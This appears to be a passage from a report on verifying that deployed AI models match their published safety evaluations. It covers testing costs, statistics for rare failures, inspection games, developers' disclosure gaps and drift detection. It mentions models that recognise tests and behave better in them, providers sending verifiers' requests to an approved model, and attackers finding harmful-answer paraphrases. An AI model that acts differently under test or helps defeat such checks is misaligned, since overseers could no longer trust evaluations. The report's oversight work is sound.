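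| Test | Cost per version | Monthly | Weekly | Daily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAL selection, median cost, one run | $800 | $9,600 | $42,000 | $292,000 |
| Seven HAL benchmarks, highest recorded costs, one run | $7,630 | $92,000 | $397,000 | $2.8 million |
| Seven HAL benchmarks, highest recorded costs, eight runs | $61,000 | $732,000 | $3.2 million | $22 million |
| AutoformBench, maximum at $200 per task, one run | $68,200 | $818,000 | $3.5 million | $25 million |

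The survey uses eight runs for a statistically credible version of HAL, which would raise the cost from the original $40,000 to about $320,000. Repeated runs matter most when an agent's results vary widely. On one customer-service test, success fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when the agent had to succeed eight times in a row. On AutoformBench, by contrast, two models that each made three attempts at 72 tasks got the same result every time on 69 of them, so further runs would have added little.

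A verifier could combine a thorough test each month with a light one each day. This would cost about $1.02 million a year, using the third row's figures for the monthly test and the first row's for the daily one. Cottier's estimate for thorough and timely evaluation is on a similar scale, perhaps millions of dollars a year.

If the suite must also be replaced every six months, each time with a new human baseline as expensive as RE-Bench's, that adds $114,000 a year. This is more than the monthly runs cost in either of the first two rows, but it would add less than 1% to the cost of daily testing with eight runs at the highest recorded costs. Fixed costs therefore matter most to a verifier who tests rarely.

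### Money, calendar time and people

Cost mainly limits how often a verifier can repeat an expensive test. It also affects which systems appear in public rankings. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, for example, shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. A million dollars a year is too much for most university groups but modest for a government.

When a suite consists of many separate tasks, evaluators can also pay to finish sooner. Kapoor and colleagues cut evaluation time from weeks to hours by running hundreds of virtual machines in parallel. But extra machines cannot shorten a single long task. In *TasteVal* (2026), which compares the experimental judgement of AI systems with that of human experts, the median run took 48 hours. If every run took that long and analysis took no time, results for a system that changed daily would always arrive a day after the tested version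 had been replaced. Under the same assumptions, coverage could reach 71% if the system changed weekly and 93% if it changed every 30 days.

Slow responses from a provider can delay even a cheap test. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026), a small study of six models, cost $363 in all, but two of the models took more than 20 hours each. Its author identifies elapsed time, not money, as the binding constraint.

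People are the hardest resource to add at short notice. They have to write new tasks and work out what scores mean. When Kapoor and colleagues searched their logs with a language model and checked a sample by hand, they found agents that had looked up the answers online. They also found that one agent program contained examples from the test, and had to discard results they had already paid for. AI systems can take over some of this work, but the main automated audits in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) cost about $160,000.

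## How many tests and how many spot-checks are enough

The cost of a reverification depends on the number of test runs and the price of each. A set of 165 questions, the size of GAIA, will almost certainly expose a fault that spoils one answer in twenty, but it has an 85% chance of missing one that spoils one answer in a thousand. A verifier who cannot test every version must also choose which ones to inspect. Verifiers can use probability theory to solve both problems fairly exactly, as long as its assumptions hold.

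### What a clean result proves

If a model fails on a share p of requests, the chance that n independent trials all pass is

(1 − p)^n

A verifier who has seen n clean trials can rule out, with 95% confidence, every failure rate for which this chance is below 5%. The boundary lies where n × ln(1 − p) equals ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the highest rate that remains possible is about

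p = 3 / n

This is the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* credits it to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. It recommends the rule to surgeons, who might otherwise take a run of operations without complications as proof of safety. Drug-safety specialists use the rule to estimate an upper limit on the risk of side effects that never appeared in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

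Bounding the failure rate at 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. Agents' attempts cost an average of $1.84 each in Kapoor and colleagues' study. At that price, the trials would cost about $55,000, though single questions cost far less.

The rule applies only if every trial passes. Cook (2023) calculates in *First time seeing a rare event* that a single failure raises the upper limit to about 4.7/n, so the same bound needs 47,000 trials. Even a good model can fail a test that allows no failures. A model that fails once in 100,000 requests, ten times less often than the claim allows, still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 30,000 trials. The verifier should decide in advance how many failures to tolerate, because a developer who is allowed to repeat the test until no trial fails will eventually pass.

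After an update, the verifier still has the previous version's results. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue for using all the available information when no failure has occurred, rather than pretending to know nothing to be cautious. If a verifier counts the old version's 30,000 clean trials at half their weight, another 15,000 are enough for the new one. But choosing that weight requires judging how much the update could have changed, which is uncertain.

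### Comparing two versions

Sometimes the verifier needs to know whether a model has got worse, not whether it meets a fixed bound. Let p₁ and p₂ be the failure rates of the old and new versions. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none, the verifier needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

trials on each version. The factor 7.85 is the square of 1.96 + 0.84, the points on the normal curve that correspond to the 5% and the 80%. To tell a failure rate of 1% from one of 2%, the verifier needs about 2,300 trials per version.

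| Failure rate | Clean trials to bound it | Trials per version to detect a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 2,300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 23,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 235,000 |

Running the same prompts on both versions can reduce the last column, because only prompts with different outcomes provide evidence of a change. If D is the share of such prompts, the verifier needs about

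n = 7.85 × D / (p₂ − p₁)²

prompts. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, a proposal for evaluating deployed systems, use this share as a measure of drift. They recommend testing each update on a permanent set of prompts and on a fresh set that reflects changed conditions.

In the earlier example, where the failure rate rises from 1% to 2%, D is about 3% if the two versions' failures are unrelated, and pairing saves nothing. If half of the old failures recur, D is 2% and about 1,600 prompts are enough. If the new version fails wherever the old one did and on another 1% of prompts, about 800 are enough, of which roughly eight would turn from pass to fail. Randomness in the answers reduces the saving, because even an unchanged model may pass a prompt once and fail it the next time.

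### Test prompts and real use

All these figures assume that the verifier draws test prompts from the same mix of requests that users send. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, came close to doing this at OpenAI. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message and had the next model write the reply. For GPT-5.4, they finalised their predictions for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the rates in real traffic.

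When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. For disallowed content, such as sexual or extremist material, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for predictions based on a set of deliberately difficult prompts. For GPT-5.4 as a whole, however, the method did no better than assuming that every rate had stayed the same. Its largest error was for the use of web search as a calculator, which was 21 times as common as predicted. Most of the large errors came from imperfect imitation of the production environment, including its tools, rather than from changes in what users asked. Rates also often varied more during one model's deployment than between one model and the next, so a measured rate can go out of date without a new release. System-prompt updates may explain part of this variation.

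Outsiders lack this traffic but can use public conversations instead. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) used about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. By the rule of three, a sample of this size has a 95% chance of showing a fault that occurs in 0.003% of conversations. The paper's estimates for three recent models were off by a factor of about three on average. The errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents' work than for the rest. A foreign institute could use the method for ordinary chat through an API, but only OpenAI has the private data to check its accuracy on OpenAI's models.

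A verifier needs a wide sample of prompts, even if it asks each one many times. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that harmless-looking changes of wording can shift a prompt's failure rate by several orders of magnitude. Suppose a verifier collects 100 answers to each of 300 prompts, and outcomes for the same prompt have a correlation of 0.1. The 30,000 answers then carry about as much information as 2,750 independent trials, so finding no failures supports an upper bound on the failure rate of only about 1 in 900.

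An attacker breaks the assumption by choosing the prompts. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful questions, without any trick wording, to five small open models. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them when asked once, but to 74% at least once in 10,000 attempts. Qwen2.5-7B answered one question on spreading xenophobia harmfully about once in 5,000 attempts, but a paraphrase of it 45% of the time. An attacker can search for such a wording and keep using it, so a low failure rate on ordinary requests doesn't limit how often an attacker succeeds. A claim about resistance to attack has to state how much effort an attack takes instead, such as how many attempts or hours an expert needs. A model that recognises tests and behaves better in them also breaks the assumption.

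### Estimating failures too rare to observe

Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million would take 3 million trials without a failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes direct sampling as infeasible for probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Several groups have therefore looked for ways to learn more from each trial.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated how likely each prompt was to produce a harmful answer, even if it had not yet done so. They then used extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, to predict how bad the worst prompt would be in a much larger set. If p is the probability that only one prompt in n exceeds, the theory suggests that

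−ln(−ln p) = A + B × ln n

for large n. The team fitted this line to the ten riskiest test prompts and extended it. When they forecast the risk for 90,000 prompts from 900, 86% of the forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings, the forecasts for the riskiest prompt were too low 34% of the time.

The method still assumes that test prompts resemble real ones, and the team never extrapolated by more than a factor of a thousand. In most experiments, they also read probabilities directly from the model. A verifier who has to estimate them from 100 answers to each of 1,000 prompts needs 100,000 answers, so counting only the prompts makes the saving look much larger than it is.

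Angell and colleagues instead make failures more common and correct for it afterwards. They alter the model's internal activations so that it gives harmful answers more often, and weight each harmful answer by

probability under the original model / probability under the altered model

The average of these weights, counting harmless answers as zero, estimates the original failure rate. With 500 samples, the method could estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000 for a given prompt, and overall it needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct testing. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) leave the model unaltered and shift sampling towards partly written answers that seem likely to end in failure. Both methods need access to the model's internals, which a verifier with only the public API does not have.

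*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a model behaves in extreme ways, using only prompts and answers. The method keeps the prompts with the most severe results, generates variants of them and repeats the process. It then multiplies the shares that passed each stage. If three rounds each keep a tenth of the prompts and a fifth of the final set crosses the threshold, the estimate is 0.1³ × 0.2, or 1 in 5,000. As few as 200 evaluations were enough to estimate how often a model produces excessively long output. The prompts are artificial strings of tokens, and the researchers warn against reading the results as rates in real use. A verifier could still apply the same set-up to two versions of a model to see whether an update had made extreme behaviour more common.

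### Inspecting some updates instead of all

Suppose a developer makes 50 updates a year, of which 3 are harmful, and a verifier inspects 10 at random. The chance that all three harmful updates are among the 40 that the verifier skips is

(40/50) × (39/49) × (38/48) = 0.504

so the chance of inspecting at least one is about 50%. It takes 27 inspections to raise this to 90%, and 31 to reach 95%.

An inspection may also miss the fault. Suppose each harmful update makes the model fail on 1% of requests, harmless versions never fail, and each inspection uses 120 prompts. The chance of seeing at least one failure when inspecting a harmful version is then 1 − 0.99^120, or 70%, so the chance of discovering at least one of the three harmful updates falls from 50% to 37%.

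Those ten inspections use 1,200 prompts in total. If the verifier spreads the same prompts over all 50 updates, at 24 each, the chance of discovery rises to 52%, although each test has only a 21% chance of exposing a harmful version. Four inspections of 300 prompts each would give just 22%. Many small tests do better here because the first prompts on a version add more to the chance of discovery than later ones. The advantage disappears if every inspection has a large fixed cost. It also disappears if harmless versions sometimes fail, because 24 prompts are too few to distinguish a 2% failure rate from a 1% rate.

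How long discovery takes depends on whether the fault persists. Assume that it stays in every later version until someone finds it, that updates arrive every 7.3 days, and that the verifier inspects each with a probability of one in five. With the 70% test, each update brings a 14% chance of discovery. It takes about seven updates on average, counting the one that introduced the fault, so the expected delay is

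(1/0.14 − 1) × 7.3 ≈ 45 days

plus the time the test takes. A perfect test would reduce this to 29 days. In about one case in six, the fault would survive the first 12 updates, or roughly three months.

A verifier has fewer chances to find a short-lived fault. After four days, Anthropic withdrew the instruction that shortened Claude Code's answers, so a verifier on this schedule would probably never have inspected it. The calculation also assumes that each inspection is a new chance to find the fault, but repeating a test will not help if the test cannot detect that kind of fault.

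### When random checks deter cheating

So far, harmful updates have been accidents. A developer might also weaken a safeguard deliberately, for instance to save computing costs, and choose a moment when it expects no inspection. Game theorists study such situations as inspection games, in which, as *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) defines them, an inspector with limited resources checks on a party that has an incentive to break the rules. If the developer keeps what it gained even after the inspector catches it, cheating does not pay when

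chance of detection × penalty > gain

With a 14% chance of detection, the penalty must be more than seven times the gain. If the penalty is only three times the gain, the chance of detection must exceed one third, so the verifier has to inspect 24 of the 50 updates with the same test. A foreign verifier with no legal power over the company may be able to threaten little more than bad publicity or a ban from the local market.

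*Inspection games in a mean field setting* (2015) notes that inspection games typically have a mixed equilibrium, in which the players choose their actions at random with certain probabilities. A developer who knew the inspection dates would cheat on the other days, and a verifier who knew when to expect cheating would inspect only then.

A developer can exploit random inspections if their number is fixed. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) describes the sequential games that Dresher and Kuhn studied during the Cold War, in which the inspected party can count the inspector's visits. A developer who knows that the verifier makes exactly ten inspections a year, and has counted ten by October, can cheat safely until January. The verifier can remove this opportunity by deciding separately whether to inspect each update, with a one-in-five chance each time. The number of inspections then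 varies, usually between 5 and 15 a year.

If the number of inspections has to stay fixed, the verifier should hold some back for later updates. Suppose two updates and one inspection remain, and the developer would lose as much by being caught as it would gain by cheating successfully. If the verifier inspects the first update half the time, the developer can wait and cheat on the second whenever the inspection has been used. Its expected gain is then half of what it would be with no inspections. The verifier does best to inspect the first update one time in three, which reduces the developer's expected gain to a third of what it would be with no inspections.

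None of this deters honest mistakes. Anthropic did not intend to make Claude Code forgetful in March 2026, so there was no decision for a penalty to deter. Heavy penalties may encourage developers to test more carefully before release, but also give them a reason to hide mistakes they find later.

### How soon an inspector has to look

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, has long had to decide how quickly it must detect a violation. According to NPPP (2014), a working paper, its safeguards aim to give timely warning if as little as one bomb's worth of material goes missing. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the agency's rule that detection time should roughly match conversion time, the time a state needs to turn the material into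 weapon components. The rule assumes that the state already has the necessary facilities, tested its processes and built the non-nuclear parts.

For an AI update, the matching time would run from its release to the first serious harm someone could do with it. Under assumptions as pessimistic as the IAEA's, an attacker would have everything ready except a model willing and able to help. A cyberattack might then take only hours, since the network attack that UK AISI simulated would take a human expert about 20 hours. A biological weapon would still require laboratory work, so it might take weeks or months. An average delay of 45 days might be acceptable for biological weapons but is far too long for cyberattacks, which call for testing before release or continuous monitoring.

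When harm arises from ordinary use, the volume of requests determines how soon it is likely to occur. Angell and colleagues give the example of a million requests a day and a failure rate of one in a million, which produces one harmful output a day on average. Thirty thousand trials without a failure could not rule out a rate almost a hundred times higher.

The IAEA's inspection goal has a quantity component, which covers the loss of a significant amount of material over a period that is usually a year, and a timeliness component, which covers abrupt diversion. According to FDD (2017), the agency gives more weight to quantity, and missing either goal is not in itself evidence of diversion. Similarly, an expired AI evaluation is not evidence that the new version is dangerous. *The Role of Timeliness in IAEA Safeguards* (Jennekens and Lovett, 1989) reports that experts disagreed about whether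 to spend effort on faster or more sensitive detection. An AI verifier faces the same choice when deciding whether to divide 1,200 prompts among ten updates or fifty.

The agency accepts longer detection times in a state once it has concluded that the state has no undeclared nuclear material or activity. Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) trace a shift from safeguards for individual facilities to an integrated approach around 2000 and a state-level one in 2004. The AI equivalent would be to check each version more lightly if embedded evaluators had already examined the developer's internal testing. That would save work, but an error in the evaluators' assessment would affect every version that received lighter checks because of it.

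The comparison has limits. Conversion times depend on chemistry and engineering, whereas the time an attacker needs may shrink with each new model. Nuclear inspectors can also measure physical objects against objective standards, and *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that AI has no comparable way to detect harmful outcomes in advance. Inspectors under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty counted missiles and read serial numbers, but *The GPT Dilemma* (2024) points out that it would be hard for inspectors to confirm which AI model a weapon uses. Accounting can also reveal that a kilogram of plutonium has been stolen, but not that a model's weights have been copied, because the original stays in place.

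Unlike an arms inspector, an AI verifier can test a public API at any hour without travelling or asking permission. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) explains that arms inspectors arrive at short notice so that a state has less time to remove signs of a violation. But software is much easier to replace than nuclear equipment. A provider can point an alias at a different snapshot almost instantly, or send only the verifier's requests to the approved model. Random timing does not help if the provider can recognise the verifier's account. The verifier then has to use accounts that look like any other customer's, or obtain proof of which model is answering.

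## Whether published evaluations can be matched to served versions

No developer publishes such proof. A verifier could still match a published result to a served model by name if the safety report identified the snapshot that the developer tested and the API returned the same name with each answer. A dishonest provider could fake both names, but the verifier would at least know which result the provider claims for which model. Two audits of public documents in 2026 found that these records are incomplete at every company they examined.

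### What nine developers disclose

Abraham and Bucknall scored nine developers that sell API access to their models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. Their Silent Updates Scorecard has 29 questions on topics such as version names, changelogs, retirement and safety reports. A yes earns one point, and a numerical answer, such as the days of notice before a model's retirement, earns up to three. The maximum is 37 points, or 35 for the two developers without a comparable chatbot. Seven hosts, companies that run other developers' models, got a separate set of four questions.

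One person did all the scoring. A co-author then checked whether the evidence, more than 270 entries with quotations and dates, justified each score and whether similar evidence had led to similar scores. But the co-author did not score the companies independently, so the study does not measure how often two raters would agree. The zeros are more reliable than the other scores because whenever all nine developers scored zero on a question, the researchers searched documentation, archived pages and system card appendices for a counterexample.

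Totals ranged from 8 points for Meta to 23 for OpenAI, with a mean of 16.4. Meta's API had a waiting list during part of the study, which may have lowered its score. The answers to individual questions are more useful than the totals, which are a poor guide to traceability because generous retirement notices cannot make up for a missing link between a report and a model.

| Disclosure | Developers, out of nine |
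|---|---|
| Uses API names that include a version or date | 9 |
| Publishes quantitative safety results | 7 |
| Compares the safety of successive versions | 6 |
| Documents a snapshot that customers can pin | 5 |
| Lists which snapshot each alias points to | 2 |
| Names the evaluated snapshot in its safety report | 1 |
| Lets an outsider match an API response to an evaluation | 0 |
| Ties its usage policy to a model version | 0 |

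Most of these companies test their models and publish the results, but they don't connect the results to the versions they serve. Anthropic comes closest, stating in its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 that the evaluations used the final released snapshot. However, some of the figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest from several internal snapshots, including some without safeguards. Taking the highest figure is prudent, but outsiders can't reproduce it on the model that Anthropic serves. They also can't verify the model name in an API response, because the provider fills it in.

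### GPT-5 from system card to API

Abraham and Bucknall use GPT-5, one of the best-documented models in the sample, to show how a published score can fail to identify the version tested. Suppose an auditor wants to confirm a safety score from OpenAI's 40-page system card. The card gives scores for `gpt-5-thinking` and `gpt-5-main`, product lines whose deployed versions changed over time. The auditor finds a dated snapshot in the API, `gpt-5-2025-08-07`, but the card does not specify which snapshot produced the scores. If the auditor's own test gives a different score, the model may have changed since the evaluation, or the auditor may have tested a different model from the start.

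The auditor might then want to know which requests the model was supposed to refuse. OpenAI's usage policies cover its whole service, so they do not show which rules applied to the evaluated version. OpenAI's terms of use also restrict benchmarking for competing systems, which could discourage the auditor from testing.

Published evaluations of `gpt-5-main` are even harder to match to a served version. In *Feature Request*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user asked for a dated snapshot of the model or a pinned version of the alias `gpt-5-chat-latest`. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company shut down that alias on 23 July 2026 and scheduled the shutdown of `gpt-5-2025-08-07` for 11 December. After that date, ordinary customers cannot test the snapshot.

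### Ten models behind one name

Between May 2024 and December 2025, DeepSeek released ten versions of its model under the same name, `deepseek-chat`. The table lists them, based on DeepSeek's *Change Log*. The last column shows how long a verifier would have had a valid result for each version if it had started a 28-day test on the release date. The verifier would have stopped the test if a new version arrived first.

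| Version | Released | Days until the next version | Days with a valid result |
|---|---|---|---|
| V2-0517 | 17 May 2024 | 42 | 14 |
| V2-0628 | 28 June 2024 | 69 | 41 |
| V2.5 | 5 September 2024 | 96 | 68 |
| V2.5-1210 | 10 December 2024 | 16 | 0 |
| V3 | 26 December 2024 | 88 | 60 |
| V3-0324 | 24 March 2025 | 150 | 122 |
| V3.1 | 21 August 2025 | 32 | 4 |
| V3.1-Terminus | 22 September 2025 | 7 | 0 |
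| V3.2-Exp | 29 September 2025 | 63 | 35 |
| V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | 144 | 116 |

Coverage would have been 65%, at a utilisation of only 0.40. So one team could have kept up with this alias for most of the two years if it had learned of each change on the day it happened. DeepSeek did publish the dates, but not always in advance. On 22 August 2025, a day after the release date in the change log, DeepSeek e-mailed customers that the API "has been fully upgraded" to V3.1 (*Important Update*, 2025). The log's entries for `deepseek-chat` describe gains in areas such as coding, mathematics and writing, but give no safety results.

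In April 2026, DeepSeek introduced names with version numbers, but the model behind a name could still change. The name `deepseek-v4-flash` first referred to a preview model, then from 31 July to a retrained one, and from 10 September to V4.1 Flash. DeepSeek measured the July model at 76.7 on the cybersecurity benchmark CyberGym and V4.1 Flash at 88.1, so customers who kept using the same name received a model that was probably better at hacking. The versioned names that all nine developers use therefore do not guarantee a fixed model.

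Researchers can miss even an announced change. *Output Discipline Sets the Floor* (2026), a study of decision-making by AI agents, describes a silent switch to V4.1 Flash on 19 September, but DeepSeek had announced the switch nine days earlier. The researchers had to discard a repeat of one of their tests. The update was not silent under Abraham and Bucknall's definition, since the change log gave a version and a date. The API response also showed the new name, `deepseek-flash`. A daily check of that field would have detected this switch but not the next one, on 17 October, when DeepSeek upgraded the model without changing the name.

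### Differences that outsiders can see but not explain

*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), covers 13 providers (seven developers and six hosts). A complete chain of custody requires a provider to identify the version it evaluated, show the served version in the API, and explain when a change in behaviour leads to a new evaluation or narrows an earlier claim. No provider met this standard in its public documents.

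The study also tested deployed systems with four probes. The first examined safety responses that redirect the user without refusing outright, which a test that counts only refusals would miss. The second compared endpoints offering DeepSeek V3, and the third compared languages within a single deployment. The fourth tested behaviour over 30 days using deterministic settings, which reduce the randomness of the answers. Behaviour varied with the type of response, where the model was served, the language and the date.

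These probes narrow down the causes only a little. The language probe used one deployment, so differences between hosts cannot explain the variation between languages, but the weights or a language-sensitive filter could. Over 30 days, a provider might have changed the weights, the system prompt or the serving software. The study concludes that no one can cleanly attribute the variation to a particular mechanism without a public link between the deployed system and an evaluated version. The findings are evidence that an evaluation may not describe what users get, but they do not show that any provider made its model less safe.

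Differences between hosts may also explain why a model's results vary. Microsoft's Azure applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own API does not have. Abraham and Bucknall found that only one of seven hosts, Together AI, disclosed the numerical precision of its models. Together AI serves OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b in a 4-bit format, while Groq serves the same model at an undisclosed precision. A host may also keep offering an old version after the developer retires it. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API in April 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock service listed it for another 143 days.

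A model's own explanations don't establish whether the served version is the one that was evaluated. *the name is not the model*, a LessWrong post, compares two routes to a Gemini model that report the same version. About a tenth of the refusals on one route, and none on the other, cited a numbered "STRICT REFUSAL" rule that did not appear in the logged prompt. The model may have invented the rule, or a hidden layer of the service may have added it.

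### Pinned versions and their retirement

Unlike an alias, a pinned snapshot lets customers choose when to move to a new model and lets a verifier repeat a test on the same weights. According to Anthropic's *Models overview*, aliases typically moved to a new snapshot within a week of its release, three weeks before a 28-day test could finish.

Pinning a model version protects claims about capability better than claims about safeguards, because the classifiers can still change. Anthropic tells customers that if a model's behaviour changes while its identifier stays the same, the most likely cause is the infrastructure around the model.

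Chatbot users get less protection, because none of the seven developers with both a chatbot and an API discloses which dated snapshot the chatbot uses. OpenAI's `chat-latest` alias follows ChatGPT's model, but the system prompt and filters may differ. In November 2026, DeepSeek offered API customers the safety check from its app, but they have to switch it on, so a verifier who leaves it off is testing a different system from the one in the app.

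Pinning also only postpones change, because providers eventually retire their snapshots. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three months for specialised variants. Preview models may get as little as two weeks, and safety or legal concerns can shorten any of these periods. Six months is enough to run several full tests and to compare the old and new models directly. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's recommended replacement for `gpt-5-2025-08-07`, came out 155 days before that snapshot's shutdown date.

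A model may be withdrawn before anyone can finish testing it. DeepSeek offered V3.2-Speciale for two weeks in December 2025, half the time a full test takes. Withdrawing a model also removes the baseline for later comparisons. METR tested GPT-4.5 before its release, but OpenAI withdrew the model from the API in July 2025. Verifiers may also have to move their tests, since OpenAI scheduled its platform for running evaluations to shut down on 30 November 2026.

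### Changelogs and system prompts

Eight of the nine developers publish a changelog or release notes, but these record new models and prices more reliably than changes to existing models. Either three or four developers document behaviour changes, as Abraham and Bucknall write four in the text but 3/9 beside it. Two flag changes relevant to safety, and two offer a machine-readable feed. OpenAI's entries for `chat-latest` give a date and link to a page with the details.

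To interpret an old result, a verifier also needs to know when an alias switched snapshots. In *Where can I check the model alias updates?*, a user of OpenAI's forum asked when `gpt-4o` started pointing to its August 2024 snapshot. The reply listed aliases and their current snapshots but not the dates of the switches, so the list doesn't show which snapshot a test measured last year.

The documents that set the standard for a safety claim can change too. *Silent Revision* (2026) compared successive versions of developers' safety frameworks, in which companies commit to particular tests and thresholds. Of the 58 material changes to evaluation methods it examined, all from revisions for which the developer had published some account, 72% were silent by the study's strict criterion and 41% by its lenient one. A model can therefore pass under a new, easier method, and a reader of the revision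 notes may not notice.

Published system prompts can help match evaluations to served versions, and Anthropic has a page for them in its documentation. With a dated log of every edit, a verifier could compare two prompts line by line and choose tests for the claims that the edit might affect. Anthropic added word limits to Claude Code in April 2026, and such a log would have revealed them on the day they took effect. But outsiders cannot confirm that the published text is the one in use, and it does not cover classifiers, routing, or the prompts that other companies write for products built on the API.

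### Why providers make unannounced changes

The best reason for updating a model silently is speed. A provider that discovers a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards, may want to block it within hours, and advance notice would give attackers time to use it. But this justifies only a short delay in disclosure, because the provider can still record the date and the affected component once the fix is in place.

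Developers have a reason to withhold details, since an attacker who knew a classifier's new threshold could adjust prompts to stay below it. They can leave the threshold out of a log and still use the log to tell verifiers that claims about safeguards need a new test. In *Feature Request*, the user who wanted a GPT-5 snapshot accepted a secret system prompt as long as the model's behaviour stayed fixed.

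Keeping a model's name after an update can also help customers. DeepSeek kept the names `deepseek-chat` and `deepseek-coder` when it merged the two models in 2024 so that existing programs would continue to work. When OpenAI corrected the image fault in GPT-6 Sol and Luna in September 2026, customers got the repair without changing their code, whereas under strict pinning they would have kept the faulty version until they switched. OpenAI also published a dated notice, so customers could know to rerun their tests.

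Announcing every trivial change would make important ones hard to notice, and Abraham and Bucknall expect providers to object to the costs, the exposure to audits and the loss of flexibility. They propose thresholds to separate important changes from trivial ones. But some of the missing information would be easy to provide. Together AI already publishes numerical precision, and Replicate, another host, identifies each deployment by a hash of its contents. None of these objections is a good reason for a safety report not to name the snapshot it describes.

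### Terms of service that restrict benchmarking

Outside tests could partly make up for poor documentation, but six of the nine developers have terms that could deter testers. Abraham and Bucknall found that, of these six, only Cohere explicitly bans benchmarking, forbidding use of its service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". Cohere also has the highest percentage score for transparency, with 22 out of 35 points. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses against competing products. The host Together AI also prohibits benchmarking.

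Companies have enforced such clauses at least once, in July 2025, when Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to Claude under a competing-product clause. Press reports mentioned benchmarking among the concerns. That dispute was between two competitors, so it is weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat a university or a foreign safety institute. A cautious institution may still hesitate to build a monitoring programme on access that the provider can withdraw.

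Abraham and Bucknall recommend a legal safe harbour for good-faith benchmarking by auditors, researchers and public bodies. Testers might have to disclose their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the provider within a fixed period. Notifying the provider in advance would reveal the tester's account, so the safe harbour would work better if testers could give notice after collecting their data.

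## Monitoring live endpoints for unannounced changes

If a provider's documents do not show when a model changed, a verifier with only a customer account can look for the change in the model's answers. The verifier repeatedly sends the same prompts to the endpoint, the address at which the provider serves the model, and checks whether the answers still follow the same pattern.

### The 2023 study of ChatGPT

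The best-known early study, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, July 2023), compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eight tasks. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime from composite numbers fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. GPT-4 also became less willing to answer sensitive questions.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) disputed many readers' conclusion that GPT-4 had got worse. They found changed behaviour but no evidence of lost capability. According to TechTalks' *The truth about ChatGPT's degrading capabilities* (2023), they noticed that every number in the original test was prime. The March model almost always guessed "prime" and the June model "composite", and the decline disappeared when they tested composite numbers. A later version of the original paper uses 500 primes and 500 composites and still finds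 a drop. But the June model called almost 99% of these numbers composite, which would score about 50% whether or not it could identify primes. It also no longer reasoned step by step when asked to, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4.

The study is weak evidence of silent updates because it compared two dated snapshots that OpenAI offered as separate versions. *ChatLog* (2023) is stronger evidence because it tested ChatGPT month after month. On one set of reading questions, ChatGPT's score fell from 58% in March to 48% in April. Scores changed in steps, between March and April and again between June and July, which suggests that OpenAI had updated the model.

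An unchanged model's answers also vary, so a verifier has to separate real changes from this background variation. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, points out that when Chen and colleagues also asked the same version the same questions twice, its answers differed 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in another.

### Change detection as a two-sample test

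Checking an endpoint for unannounced changes is a two-sample problem in statistics. Let P be the distribution of answers the endpoint gave last week and Q the distribution it gives now. The verifier takes a sample from each and tests the hypothesis that P = Q.

The verifier computes a statistic that grows as the two samples become less alike, then runs a permutation test to see how large this statistic gets by chance. It pools all the answers, then repeatedly splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes and recomputes the statistic, perhaps a thousand times. The p-value is the share of random splits whose statistic is at least as large as the original. If it is below a chosen threshold, often 5%, the verifier concludes that the endpoint has changed.

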